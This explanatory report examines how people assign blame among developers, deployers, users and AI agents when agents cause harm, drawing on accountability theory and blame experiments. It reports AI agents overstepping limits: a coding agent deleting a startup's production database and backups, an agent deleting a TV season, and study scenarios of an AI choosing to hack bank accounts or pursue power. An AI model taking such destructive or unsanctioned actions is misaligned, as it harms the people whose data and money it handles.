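# Who the public blames when autonomous AI systems cause harm, and what that does to accountability

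## The parties to an AI failure and what accountability requires

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as moving money or editing files, with limited human direction. A person can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent that takes a wrong step has already changed something by the time anyone looks. When that change does damage, people may blame the company that made the AI, the organisation that deployed it, the person who gave the instruction, or even the system itself. Their choice affects who pays for the damage and who has a reason to prevent the next accident.

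*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty to how people and agents divide the work. The human sets the goal. The agent chooses the means, revises them as new information comes in, calls on other software or agents, and acts directly on outside systems. A person can therefore make a reasonable request and have the agent fulfil it in a way nobody would have approved.

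### A bookkeeping agent deletes a client's records

Suppose an accounting firm runs a bookkeeping agent that depends on a model another company built. An employee asks the agent to tidy the files, and it deletes a client's records.

The company that built the model is the developer. The accounting firm is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to work or offers it to others. A company that runs its own model is both developer and deployer. The employee, who instructs the system, is the user. The client is the victim, whom Reed and colleagues call the recipient, meaning someone who experiences the AI's action but had no part in producing it. The European Union's AI Act instead calls the developer the "provider" and uses "deployer" for the party that Reed and colleagues call the user.

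Each party knows something the others don't. The developer knows the model's limits and many of the ways it fails, but not what any given customer will do with it. The firm chose the task and the agent's permissions, probably with much less technical skill than the developer. The employee knows the files and what she meant by "tidy", but may never have heard of the model's weak points. Reed and colleagues add that commercial secrecy keeps parties further down the chain from learning about risks, and that some risks appear only when the parts work together, so no party could have found them alone.

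Something close to this happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wiped the live customer database and all its backups while working on a routine task. The outage lasted 30 hours. The agent had production-level access to the systems of Railway, PocketOS's cloud host, and in TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* the founder, Jer Crane, blames "systemic failures" and not just one mistaken command. Railway's backup design supports his view. The technology site Botcrawl notes that wiping a storage volume on Railway also deleted its backups, which most customers would not expect. PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway all had a part in the deletion, though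 Railway later recovered the data.

In October 2026 an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality competition show. Landymore (2026) covered the loss under the headline *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, which puts the blame on the agent and names no company.

### Cause, blame, payment and explanation

People who ask who was "responsible" for the lost records may be asking who caused the loss, who is to blame for it, who must pay for it, or who must answer for it. These can be different parties.

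In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) starts from the usual test of causation, under which an act or omission is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Suppose the developer's model sometimes deletes too much, the firm let the agent delete files without asking anyone, and the employee gave a loose instruction. If any one of these had been different, the records would have survived. All three parties meet the test, as does the agent's own action, so the test does little to distinguish between them.

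Blame is a judgement that someone is at fault, and it requires more than causation. Thompson holds that ignorance and compulsion excuse people from blame, unless the ignorance is itself negligent. An employee who had no reason to suspect that tidying could lead to deletion therefore has a good defence, but a firm that never checked the agent's permissions does not.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for a harm, and lawmakers can impose it with or without fault. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, describes a proposal of each kind in the US Congress. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make a developer liable for failing to reasonably restrict its models' hacking capabilities. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Under a rule like Trahan's, a developer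 could owe money even if nobody thought it had done anything wrong.

The last relationship, the duty to answer, is accountability in the strict sense. The accounting firm's senior partner may never have worked with the agent and may have been careful in everything she did, but the client will still expect her to explain what happened and can leave if she refuses.

### What makes an explanation count as accountability

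Politicians and companies use "accountability" for almost anything admirable, which makes it hard to say when it is missing. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

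If the developer in the bookkeeping case published a candid post about the deletion, that would be transparency under Bovens's definition but not accountability, because no particular person or body could question the developer or judge its answer. Transparency can help a forum do its work but can't replace one. Scholars have disagreed about whether consequences belong in the definition. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from merely supplying information. No sanction has to follow in practice, and the possible sanction can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. The forum doesn't have to impose it either. For example, an ombudsman with no power to punish can expose a failure and leave parliament to act on it.

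Bovens wrote about public bodies, but his list of forums also fits the accounting firm fairly well. Courts apply the law, regulators and auditors inspect, and professional associations, which accountants have, discipline their members. Clients and interest groups demand explanations, usually with weaker powers. The remaining forums are politicians, voters and the press. These forums want different information and apply different standards, so a firm could satisfy a court that it broke no law and still fall short of its professional body's standards.

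The agent itself would be hard to hold accountable as the actor. It can produce an explanation on request, but Reed and colleagues point out that a language model's account of its own reasoning is not necessarily true, and a bookkeeping agent has no money or licence to lose. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) nevertheless argues for developing ways to hold an AI accountable, or else an entity associated with it, such as its owner. For the bookkeeping agent, the practical option is to hold the associated entities accountable, which means the firm and the developer.

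### Accountability as feedback

Explanations and penalties come after the harm, when the records are already gone, but they can help prevent future harm. Outsiders observe an outcome, infer who controlled it, and penalise that party. Parties that expect a penalty take more care beforehand, and how much more depends on its size and likelihood. Bovens calls this the learning perspective on accountability: the threat of sanctions pushes organisations to find better ways of working, and because the process is public, others in the same position learn what people expect of them. Botcrawl reports that after the PocketOS deletion, Railway's chief executive wrote that the company had moved such deletions into a delayed process. This change presumably makes its other customers safer.

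Researchers have studied this loop most closely in elections. Economic voting means rewarding or punishing a government at the polls for the state of the economy, and political scientists have decades of surveys on it. In *Context and the Economic Vote*, Duch and Stevenson (2005) draw on 163 surveys from 18 countries and distinguish two accounts of what voters are doing.

According to the sanctioning account, voters hire politicians to look after the economy, knowing that politicians may shirk. Because voters can observe prices and jobs but not effort, they punish bad results to deter shirking. The accounting firm's client is in the same position, since he can see that his records are missing but not how carefully anyone configured the agent.

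On the selection account, voters are trying to pick competent managers, and the economy is evidence of competence. Luck also moves the economy, so a rational voter gives this evidence a weight between zero and one. In the simplest calculation, the weight is C / (C + L), where C is the variance in results due to differences in competence and L is the variance due to luck. If the two are equal, the weight is one half. If L is nine times C, the weight falls to one tenth, and a bad year is weak evidence about the government. The same reasoning applies when an accounting firm loses a client's records. If careful firms hardly ever lose files, one loss is strong evidence that the firm is careless. If every firm that uses the model loses files now and then, the client learns little about his own accountant and perhaps a good deal about the model.

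Rising, Lawless and Riccardi (2024) reported that voters had ousted incumbents in 40 of 54 elections in Western democracies since the pandemic. The count doesn't separate the economy from other grievances, but it gives an idea of how severely voters can punish governments, including those that did not start the shock. It is less certain whether this punishment makes governments behave better. Healy and Malhotra (2013) conclude in their research review, *Retrospective Voting Reconsidered*, that voters who judge past performance sometimes give officials effective incentives and sometimes do not. Their model, as Moffett summarises it in a later paper, has four steps: observation, evaluation, attribution and manifestation (the vote itself). A mistake at any step undermines the incentive. Clarity of responsibility, or how easily outsiders can tell which party controlled an outcome, matters at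 the attribution step.

AI companies face no elections, which weakens the comparison with governments. Voters judge a government on a known date whether or not anything has gone wrong, and they can remove it in a single vote. Courts, customers, regulators and politicians can sanction a developer, but each acts on its own timetable and evidence. Many of the people a developer's models might harm are not its customers. In the bookkeeping case, the client's contract is with the accounting firm, and he may not know whose model the firm was running, so he can hardly take his business away from the developer.

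In the United States, these other forums were all active by the autumn of 2026. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", which makes the courts the main forum. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes a Federal Trade Commission investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety evaluator METR, and a speech in which the commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, objected to language that treats agents as persons. He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Election research can offer evidence about the middle of the loop, where people infer from a bad result who controlled it, but it cannot show how heavy the penalty on an AI company will be.

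### Where the feedback breaks

Outsiders may blame nobody, blame a party that did not control the outcome, or blame the right party but have no way to impose consequences on it. In all three cases, the party that could have prevented the harm has less reason to prevent the next one.

Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) helps explain how a serious harm can end with nobody to blame. It describes the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Organisations of every kind have this problem, and people in them can excuse themselves by saying that if they hadn't done it, someone else would have. Thompson later observed that if the excuse works for one person, it works for each of the others, and then nobody is responsible. In the bookkeeping case,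 the developer can point to the firm's permissions, the firm to the developer's model, and the employee to any colleague who would have typed the same words.

The other idea is the responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. The maker of an ordinary machine hands control to the operator along with the manual. After that, the operator is responsible for normal use and the maker for defects. This division breaks down when a machine keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor, who misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the operator did not command it. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible, since nobody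 had enough control.

The two problems call for different remedies. Better records can help with the problem of many hands, where people contributed to the failure but outsiders can't tell who did what. If Matthias is right, even complete records would only show that no human had enough control. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends his argument to current AI agents, on the grounds that developers, deployers and users all lack complete control over what an agent does.

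Complete control is a demanding standard, though, and Matthias allowed in a note that the lift's maker might still be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning of the dangers. Thompson's account of negligence extends responsibility further, because an executive need not have foreseen the particular mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were probable. After PocketOS, a developer or a firm can hardly claim that such mistakes were unforeseeable in an agent with permission to delete files. The responsibility gap is therefore narrower for the bookkeeping agent than it was for the lift, and it narrows further with each incident that people hear about. Members of the public seem willing to hold developers responsible in any case. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants still judged developers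 causally responsible when the AI played the leading part.

If people will blame somebody, the greater danger may be that they blame the wrong party. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of how agents fail, leaves open whether responsibility should lie with an agent's owner, the user who triggered the action, or the organisation that deployed it. An accounting firm under pressure from an angry client will settle the question quickly. Suppose it dismisses the employee. The client sees that somebody has been punished, but the developer hears nothing and the agent can still delete without asking. The next employee can word her instructions more carefully, but she cannot change the agent's permissions. Thompson makes the general point that punishing people for things they could not reasonably think were their responsibility is unfair and tends not to work.

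The public can also blame the right party without that party facing any consequences. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own. Stanciuc quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil as saying of agents that do what would be a crime for a human, "And yet no one could be liable under current law." The accounting firm's client is better placed than most victims because he has a contract and a known firm to sue. A stranger whose systems an agent breaks into has no contract with anyone involved, and could recover nothing even if they knew which company built the agent.

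## How people choose among the system, its user and its developer

The client who discovers that his records are gone will probably blame someone long before he learns about the agent's permissions or the model's weaknesses. Psychologists have studied for decades how people assign blame, mostly to other people and more recently to machines. They broadly agree on what information matters, but disagree about whether people weigh it before blaming someone or use it afterwards to justify blame they have already assigned.

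### The steps to a judgement of blame

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) sets out the Path Model of Blame, in which people reach blame in steps. An observer first notices an event that violates a norm, which takes little effort and isn't yet blame. Next the observer works out whether a person or group caused the event. If nobody did, the observer may be angry or sad but has no one to blame. If somebody did, the observer judges whether they acted intentionally, and what the observer considers next depends on that judgment.

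When people assign blame for an intentional act, they consider the person's reasons. They blame someone who smashes a car window to steal a bag much more than someone who smashes it to rescue a child. They blame someone for an unintentional event only if they think that person had both an obligation to prevent it and the capacity to do so. Capacity means being able to foresee the event and to stop it.

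These judgments follow a logical order, because it makes sense to ask why someone did something on purpose only after deciding that they did it on purpose. But people can make them quickly. When they hear of a school shooting, they judge causation, intention and the lack of any justification at once.

The evidence is strongest for intention. Even five-year-olds treat deliberate harm as worse than accidental harm. The evidence for obligation is thinner because most experimenters use stories in which the obligation is obvious. But Malle and colleagues cite work from 1986 in which participants held people higher up a hierarchy to stronger obligations and blamed them more for bad outcomes. If that carries over to AI, it should direct blame towards firms and away from their junior employees.

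In the bookkeeping case, the deletion violates a norm, and the employee, the firm and the developer all helped to cause it. None of them wanted the records gone, so their blame depends on their obligation and capacity to prevent the deletion. The employee had a duty to look after client files, but she couldn't foresee that tidying would mean deletion and had no power over the agent's permissions. The firm had taken the client's money and could have made the agent ask before deleting anything. The developer knew that its model sometimes deletes too much, but its obligation to a client it had never heard of is easier to dispute. A careful client would blame the firm most and the employee least. That order could change if, for example, the employee had clicked through a warning.

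It is less clear whether the client will blame the agent. The agent selected deletion as a means to its goal, so the client might see the act as intentional and consider the agent's reasons, and tidying is a poor reason for destroying someone's accounts. But Malle and colleagues hold that people blame only those who can understand norms and adjust their behaviour to them. A client who thinks software can't do this will treat the agent as part of the mechanism that caused the loss and look for a person to blame.

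*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies, with 1,153 participants, on harmful decisions by AI systems. Participants blamed developers and users heavily, and blamed them more when the system's explanation revealed discrimination by race or gender. Blame for the system depended mainly on whether the participant thought blaming a machine was appropriate, and hardly on how unfair or harmful the decision was. Participants who thought it was appropriate blamed the system as much as the humans, while the others didn't blame it, so an average blame score for an AI may describe few people.

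### When blame comes before the evidence

*Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000) presents people as less orderly in assigning blame than the Path Model does. Its culpable control model starts from three kinds of control that a person can have over a harm, and more control of any kind means more blame. Control over behaviour means that the person acted freely and on purpose. Causal control is how much the behaviour contributed to the result. Control over the outcome means that the person wanted the result and foresaw how it would come about.

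Alicke's account resembles other theories so far, but adds that people react emotionally to the event and everyone in it before they have assessed anyone's control. Irrelevant things, such as a person's reputation or social group, can set off the reaction. People then review the evidence in a way that favours blaming whoever they reacted to most badly, which Alicke calls blame validation. They exaggerate that person's control, accept weaker proof or look for evidence to support blaming them. He argues that people blame by default and often adjust too little for mitigating circumstances.

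One of his earlier experiments, in *Culpable Causation* (1992), shows the effect. Participants read about a driver who had an accident while speeding. They named him as the main cause more often if he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents, even though what he meant to hide had no bearing on how the crash happened.

This result is awkward for any theory in which people judge causation before blame. In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to the Path Model, Spellman argues that the two judgements may repeatedly influence each other. Malle and colleagues accept that emotion and motive can distort every step. They put more trust in a social check, because people who blame someone in public have to give grounds that others can test. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later restatement of the model, adds that communities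 set standards of evidence for blame. The check should work better in a courtroom than in the first hour after an incident, when few people have any facts to test.

People also tend to see the action closest to the harm as its cause, but Kevin Reuter and colleagues found in 2014 that this tendency almost disappears when an earlier person in the chain did something wrong and the last one didn't. AI agents are an unusual test of this tendency because the software usually takes the last action before the harm, and many people doubt that software can be at fault.

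### An AI told to make money

María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado tested these ideas in five experiments, reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. British and American participants read that a widely used AI had hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after a request from a user. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without each party.

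The average blame scores were as follows.

| Story | Human user | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack (first experiment) | 45 | 78 | not in story |
| User orders the hacking | 87 | 47 | not in story |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | not in story |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | not in story |
| Roles swapped: AI orders the hacking, human does it | 87 | 57 | not in story |
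| Roles swapped: AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 94 | 26 | not in story |
| User orders the hacking, developer ignored test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asks for money, developer tested too little | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| User orders the hacking, AI split in two | 93 | 48 (model), 50 (tool) | not in story |
| User asks for money, AI split in two | 28 | 70 (model), 79 (tool) | not in story |

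In the first experiment, with 50 participants, Brown asked the AI only to "generate money quickly", and the AI worked out the hacking on its own. Participants blamed the AI far more than Brown. When they explained their ratings, they mentioned intent or foresight in 26% of responses, the AI's autonomy in 20% and a broken norm in 18%.

The second experiment varied the AI's autonomy across three groups of 50 to 60 people each. At the lowest level, Brown ordered the AI to break into the bank. At the middle level, he set the goal and the AI chose how to achieve it. At the highest level, he only told the AI about his political ambitions and his need for campaign money, and the AI began seeking power and money on its own initiative.

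A great deal of blame shifted from Brown to the AI between the lowest and middle levels, but none shifted between the middle and highest. Participants apparently cared who had chosen the crime, and once the AI had chosen it, further independence made no difference. Oddly, Brown's blame score was still 49 at the highest level, where he had asked for nothing. Some participants blamed him heavily and others hardly at all (the standard deviation was 35), but the average looks more like Alicke's default blame than a judgement about what Brown could have prevented.

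When Brown ordered the hacking, participants blamed him more, even though the AI acted last. Carro and Lagnado contrast this with an earlier experiment in which one human instigated a harm and another carried it out. Participants in that experiment generally picked the one who carried it out. A human accomplice can refuse, but participants may have seen the AI as more like a tool under Brown's control.

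Carro and Lagnado's third experiment, with 160 participants, supports this reading. It swapped the roles, so that the AI instructed Brown, who did the hacking himself. Brown received 94 for choosing the crime and 87 for carrying it out under orders, a difference of 7 points, compared with about 26 points for the AI. Participants accepted following instructions as a partial excuse for the AI but barely excused Brown for it.

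### What happens when a developer enters the story

The fourth experiment, with 159 participants in the analysis, let people blame the company that developed the AI. In one version, Brown ordered the hacking, and the developer had learned in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, Brown asked only for money, and the developer had failed to run adequate security tests.

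Participants blamed the developer heavily in both versions, with scores of 78 and 82, which were not statistically different. In one version the developer had never looked for the danger, and in the other it had found the danger and carried on. The versions also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the developer's knowledge, but it gives developers little reason to expect that ignorance will protect them from blame.

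Adding a developer also reduced the blame people assigned to Brown in the version where he only asked for money. His blame fell from about 50 in the second experiment to 36, a drop that was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.044). The AI's fell from 74 to 68, which was not significant. However, the gap between the two did not change significantly, so the AI's blame may have fallen by a similar amount.

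The comparison is also weak because different people read the two stories, which differed in more than the developer. In the newer one, Brown went grocery shopping while the AI worked unsupervised, which should have raised his blame. The newer story also left out that he wanted the money for a political campaign. The first experiment left this out too, and his blame there was 45. The drop from that score is about 9 points instead of 13.

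If the effect is real, the Path Model could explain it. Brown didn't intend a theft, so his blame depends on whether he should and could have prevented it. A developer that is supposed to test its product had a clearer duty to prevent it and a better chance of doing so. Participants' ratings of how well Brown could have foreseen the theft fell from 42 to 25 when the story included the developer. The AI was blamed for choosing to hack, which another party's negligence doesn't excuse. The model also predicts that adding a developer won't reduce the blame on a user who wanted the theft. When Brown ordered the hacking, his blame was rated 87 without the developer and 88 with it.

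### What happens when the system is split in two

In the fifth experiment, which had 160 participants, Carro and Lagnado described the AI in more detail but added no new person to the story. The AI was now a language model that interpreted Brown's request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool" that had access to the necessary resources and carried them out. Brown made the same request for money as before, but his blame fell from about 50 to 28. This time the direct test was significant, so splitting the AI into two parts did change his blame relative to the AI's.

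Participants rated everyone's blame separately, and the scores did not have to add up to 100. The language model received 70 and the tool 79, which average about the same as the 74 for the undivided AI. Splitting the system in two left each part with roughly as much blame as the whole had received, and participants blamed the user much less.

Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants spread responsibility across the components and had less left for the human. That fits the causation ratings, in which the language model scored 69 and the undivided AI scored 80. It fits the blame scores less well, because blame for the AI's parts didn't fall. Alternatively, the technical detail may have made Brown seem further from the theft and less able to foresee it. His foreseeability score dropped from 42 to 18. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and its story, like the one with the developer,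 left out the political campaign. Even compared with his score of 45 in the first experiment, Brown's blame fell by 17 points. As before, blame didn't fall for a user who ordered the hacking.

The public usually hears about real incidents as involving several separate components. The PocketOS deletion involved a coding agent from one company, a model from another and a cloud host from a third. If the result carries over to real incidents, reports that name each component should reduce blame for the person who typed the instruction. It might also matter which company made which part, because participants blamed the acting tool somewhat more than the model that directed it. But the two parts in the experiment had no separate owners, so nobody knows whether people would also blame the tool's maker more than the model's.

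### Why studies disagree about machines and humans

Researchers have reported conflicting results on whether people blame machines more than humans, less or about equally. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers compared. Participants in driving studies have often blamed the automated system more, while those in a study set in agriculture blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation that made the same decision.

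In the bank experiments, whether people blame the AI or the human more depends on which human the AI is compared with. People blamed an AI that chose to hack more than the user who asked it for money, by 74 to 50, but they blamed a human who made the same choice more than the AI, by 94 to 74. The user was careless but did not choose to hack. Who acted last also matters. When the instruction was only to make money, participants put most of the blame on whoever did the hacking, human or machine.

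In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents in a Mental Health Context* (Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, 2025), 298 participants read about a patient who self-harmed a few hours after talking to either an AI therapist or a human on a helpline. They blamed the AI and the human equally, whether the therapist had shown high, medium or low empathy. But they blamed a low-empathy human much more than his supervisor, and a low-empathy AI no more than its developer. When the AI showed medium or low empathy, they also thought its developer was better able to foresee the harm than the AI was. A low-empathy employee therefore seems to draw blame away from his employer more than a low-empathy AI draws it away from its developer.

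The results also depend on whom participants can rate. When they could rate only Brown and the AI, they gave the AI the highest score whenever it had chosen the crime. When they could also rate the developer, they gave the developer the highest score. A researcher who leaves out the company could easily report that the public blames AI, when people would have preferred to blame the company.

### Whether the wording matters

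Critics often worry that describing AI in human terms will lead people to blame the machine and forget its makers. Experiments in *Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2024) give this some support. The 145 participants read short accounts of accidents, such as a metal rod impaling a car-plant worker in the shoulder. The accounts were identical except that some attributed the accident to a "machine" and others to an "autonomous robot". Participants blamed the robot more than the machine, by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and thought it more able to plan and control itself. They blamed the manager in charge of safety just as much in either case.

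Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, looked for a broader effect. They gave Americans without a computing background several pages of ordinary articles about AI. Half of the main groups read versions in which language models "think" and make decisions, and half read versions that referred only to mechanisms and patterns. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the "developer or deployer" and the AI system by responsibility for a series of harms. In one, a restaurant's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours and a customer arrives when it is closed.

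Across the 718 participants in the main groups, humanlike wording had little or no effect on the rankings. For articles about language models alone, the evidence was clear for the developer's ranking but inconclusive for the other two. A separate group of 97 participants became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society after reading alarming articles about AI catastrophe, but they ranked users and developers much as before.

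The two results are compatible. Dawtry and Callan changed the name of the thing that hurt someone, and even that had only a small effect. Hou and colleagues changed the background reading and then asked about other incidents, with a ranking too coarse to detect small shifts. Neither study tested years of exposure. Still, a headline that blames "an AI agent" probably does more harm by leaving out the company's name than by using humanlike grammar.

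### What polls ask

Opinion polls reach a broader public than most experiments, but they rarely describe a specific incident. Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults. Asked "Who bears the most responsibility for harmful political content generated by AI systems?", respondents ranked four options, including "The platform where the content was posted".

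Only 12% ranked the platform first, while 32% ranked it second, 34% third and 21% last. The title therefore overstates the result a little. A respondent who ranks the platform second may still think it deserves a good deal of blame, and a forced ranking doesn't measure how much. The poll is also about content that someone posts, and a platform that hosts a fake video has less control over it than an accounting firm has over its own bookkeeping agent. The poll suggests that people don't automatically blame the most visible company, but it doesn't show whom they would blame for an agent that deletes files or moves money.

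### What news readers don't know

The experiments used paid online volunteers, but a more important limit is that their stories tell participants who did what. In the bank experiments, participants learned that "investigations confirmed" the AI had done the hacking, and that it had chosen the method by itself. They also knew exactly what Brown had typed and what testing the developer had skipped, so they had the answer to every step of the Path Model.

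Study questions also direct participants' attention. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, interviewed 28 non-experts and found that they seldom raised bad behaviour by AI when talking about the technology in general, but discussed it readily once she asked. Participants who have to score an AI's blame out of 100 may be forming a judgement that would never have occurred to them while reading the news.

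Someone who reads about a real incident typically has a headline, an angry customer's account and perhaps a company statement. She may not know whether the user gave a reckless order or a sensible one, and the experiments suggest that this difference alone can change the user's blame by nearly 40 points. If she knows only that an AI agent deleted a season of television, she can't take the agent's permissions or the developer's tests into account either. If Alicke is right, she will fill in much of what she doesn't know from her first reaction.

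## Why the nearest human is often blamed

News reports about an accident with an automated system often focus on the person at the controls. Reporters can identify that person within hours, and the person has usually done something wrong or failed to act. It takes much longer to find out how engineers designed the system and which faults managers knew about.

### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, because the failure appears to be the nearest operator's fault.

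Elish developed the idea from accidents that happened long before AI agents existed. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. The operators had made it worse, but they were working with wrong information, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite problems with a clogged pipe.

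Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. He should have lowered it. But the plane had become so steep that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, which came back whenever a pilot did lower the nose. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion.

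Elish expects moral crumple zones mostly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses when technicians typed commands quickly, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. The public didn't hear about the first overdose for almost two years, so investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way of knowing that anything was wrong unless patients reported pain. Elish chose her cases to explain the idea, so they can't show how common moral crumple zones are.

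### Being in the loop and being in control

Companies often reassure the public that there is a "human in the loop", meaning someone who monitors the system or approves its actions. That person controls the outcome only if she has accurate information, enough time, and the authority and skill to act. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked accurate information. Two of the three Air France pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, and Elish cites decades of research showing that attention and skill decline when automation does most of the work. The person has to take over at the most difficult moments, after long periods with little practice.

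Regulations can strengthen the tendency to blame the nearest human. Under US aviation regulations, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. Regulators also count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. So when a handover goes badly, the autopilot can still count as having worked, which leaves the pilot to blame.

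### Experiments on lending errors

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, tested whether people assign more responsibility to a human who works with an AI than to one who works with another human. In four studies with 1,801 participants in total, people read about a two-member team, either two humans or a human and an AI, that processed loans at a bank. An audit found that the team had made a mistake, but the story did not show which member had made it. Participants divided responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, with higher numbers putting more of it on the human they were judging. In some versions that human was the participant.

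| Study and mistake | Human judged | Partner is human | Partner is AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discriminatory lending | Participant | 41 | 48 |
| 2: falsified client finances | Employee | 51 | 65 |
| 2: wrong file numbers | Employee | 54 | 65 |
| 3: loans too large to repay | Participant | 48 | 59 |
| 4: discriminatory lending | Employee | 55 | 64 |
| 4: discriminatory lending | Participant | 45 | 56 |

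Participants gave the human a share of responsibility 7 to 14 points higher when the partner was an AI than when it was a colleague. This held for both trivial and serious mistakes, and even when participants were judging themselves, though people usually like to shift blame elsewhere. In the first study, the human's share was still below 50, so participants held the AI slightly more responsible. The studies therefore show that a human looks more responsible beside an AI than beside a colleague, but not that people always hold the human more responsible than the AI.

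Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. They argue that people see the AI as confined by its instructions and assigned role, and so see the human as the one who could have questioned or overruled a decision. In the second study, participants also rated how autonomous each team member was. These ratings statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points that the AI partner added to the human's share, leaving more than half of the effect unexplained. The researchers measured beliefs about autonomy but didn't change them, so they can't be sure that the beliefs caused the shift.

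The researchers tested two other explanations and found support for neither. The first was that AI makes workers feel replaceable, so they claim responsibility to feel that they matter. But participants with an AI partner felt no more threatened than the others, and those who did feel threatened took less responsibility. The second was that people excuse the AI because they think it has no mind. Participants did credit the AI with much less of a mind than a human colleague, but this didn't predict how they divided responsibility.

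The researchers did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publicly commit to their hypotheses and analyses in advance. All four studies used short stories about bank lending. The slider had only two ends, so participants who thought the bank or the AI's vendor was at fault had no way to say so, and some may have assigned the company's share of the blame to its employee.

### When a driver shares control with a car

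Driving provides the longest record of how people assign blame when humans and machines share control. Awad, Levine and six colleagues (2020) asked people about fictional crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. The main driver steered, while the second monitored and could intervene. Each driver was either a human or a machine.

When only one driver made a mistake, participants put most of the blame on that driver, human or machine. When both were at fault, because the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second failed to intervene, participants blamed the human more. The gap was about 17 points out of 100 in the first two studies and about 11 points when the story looked like a newspaper article. It was only 2.6 points when a representative sample of 2,000 Americans read the same kind of article. The effect is probably real, but it seems smaller than the early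 studies found.

Participants in the first study also blamed the main driver, a machine, less when the second driver was human. Its average score for blame and causation was 68 when paired with another machine and 57 when paired with a human, although it made the same mistake in both cases.

In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) had participants read about a car with a single driver, either human or machine. Participants blamed the machine more than the human for the same mistake, even though they thought the machine would find the situations harder. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard but couldn't confirm it. Their result is compatible with the other paper's seemingly opposite finding, because a machine driving alone has no human beside it to share the blame.

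A human driver may also have had little chance of preventing the crash. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Siebert and colleagues, 2022) argues that it is unreasonable to expect people to stay alert while the car drives and then take over immediately when it fails.

### The safety driver in Tempe

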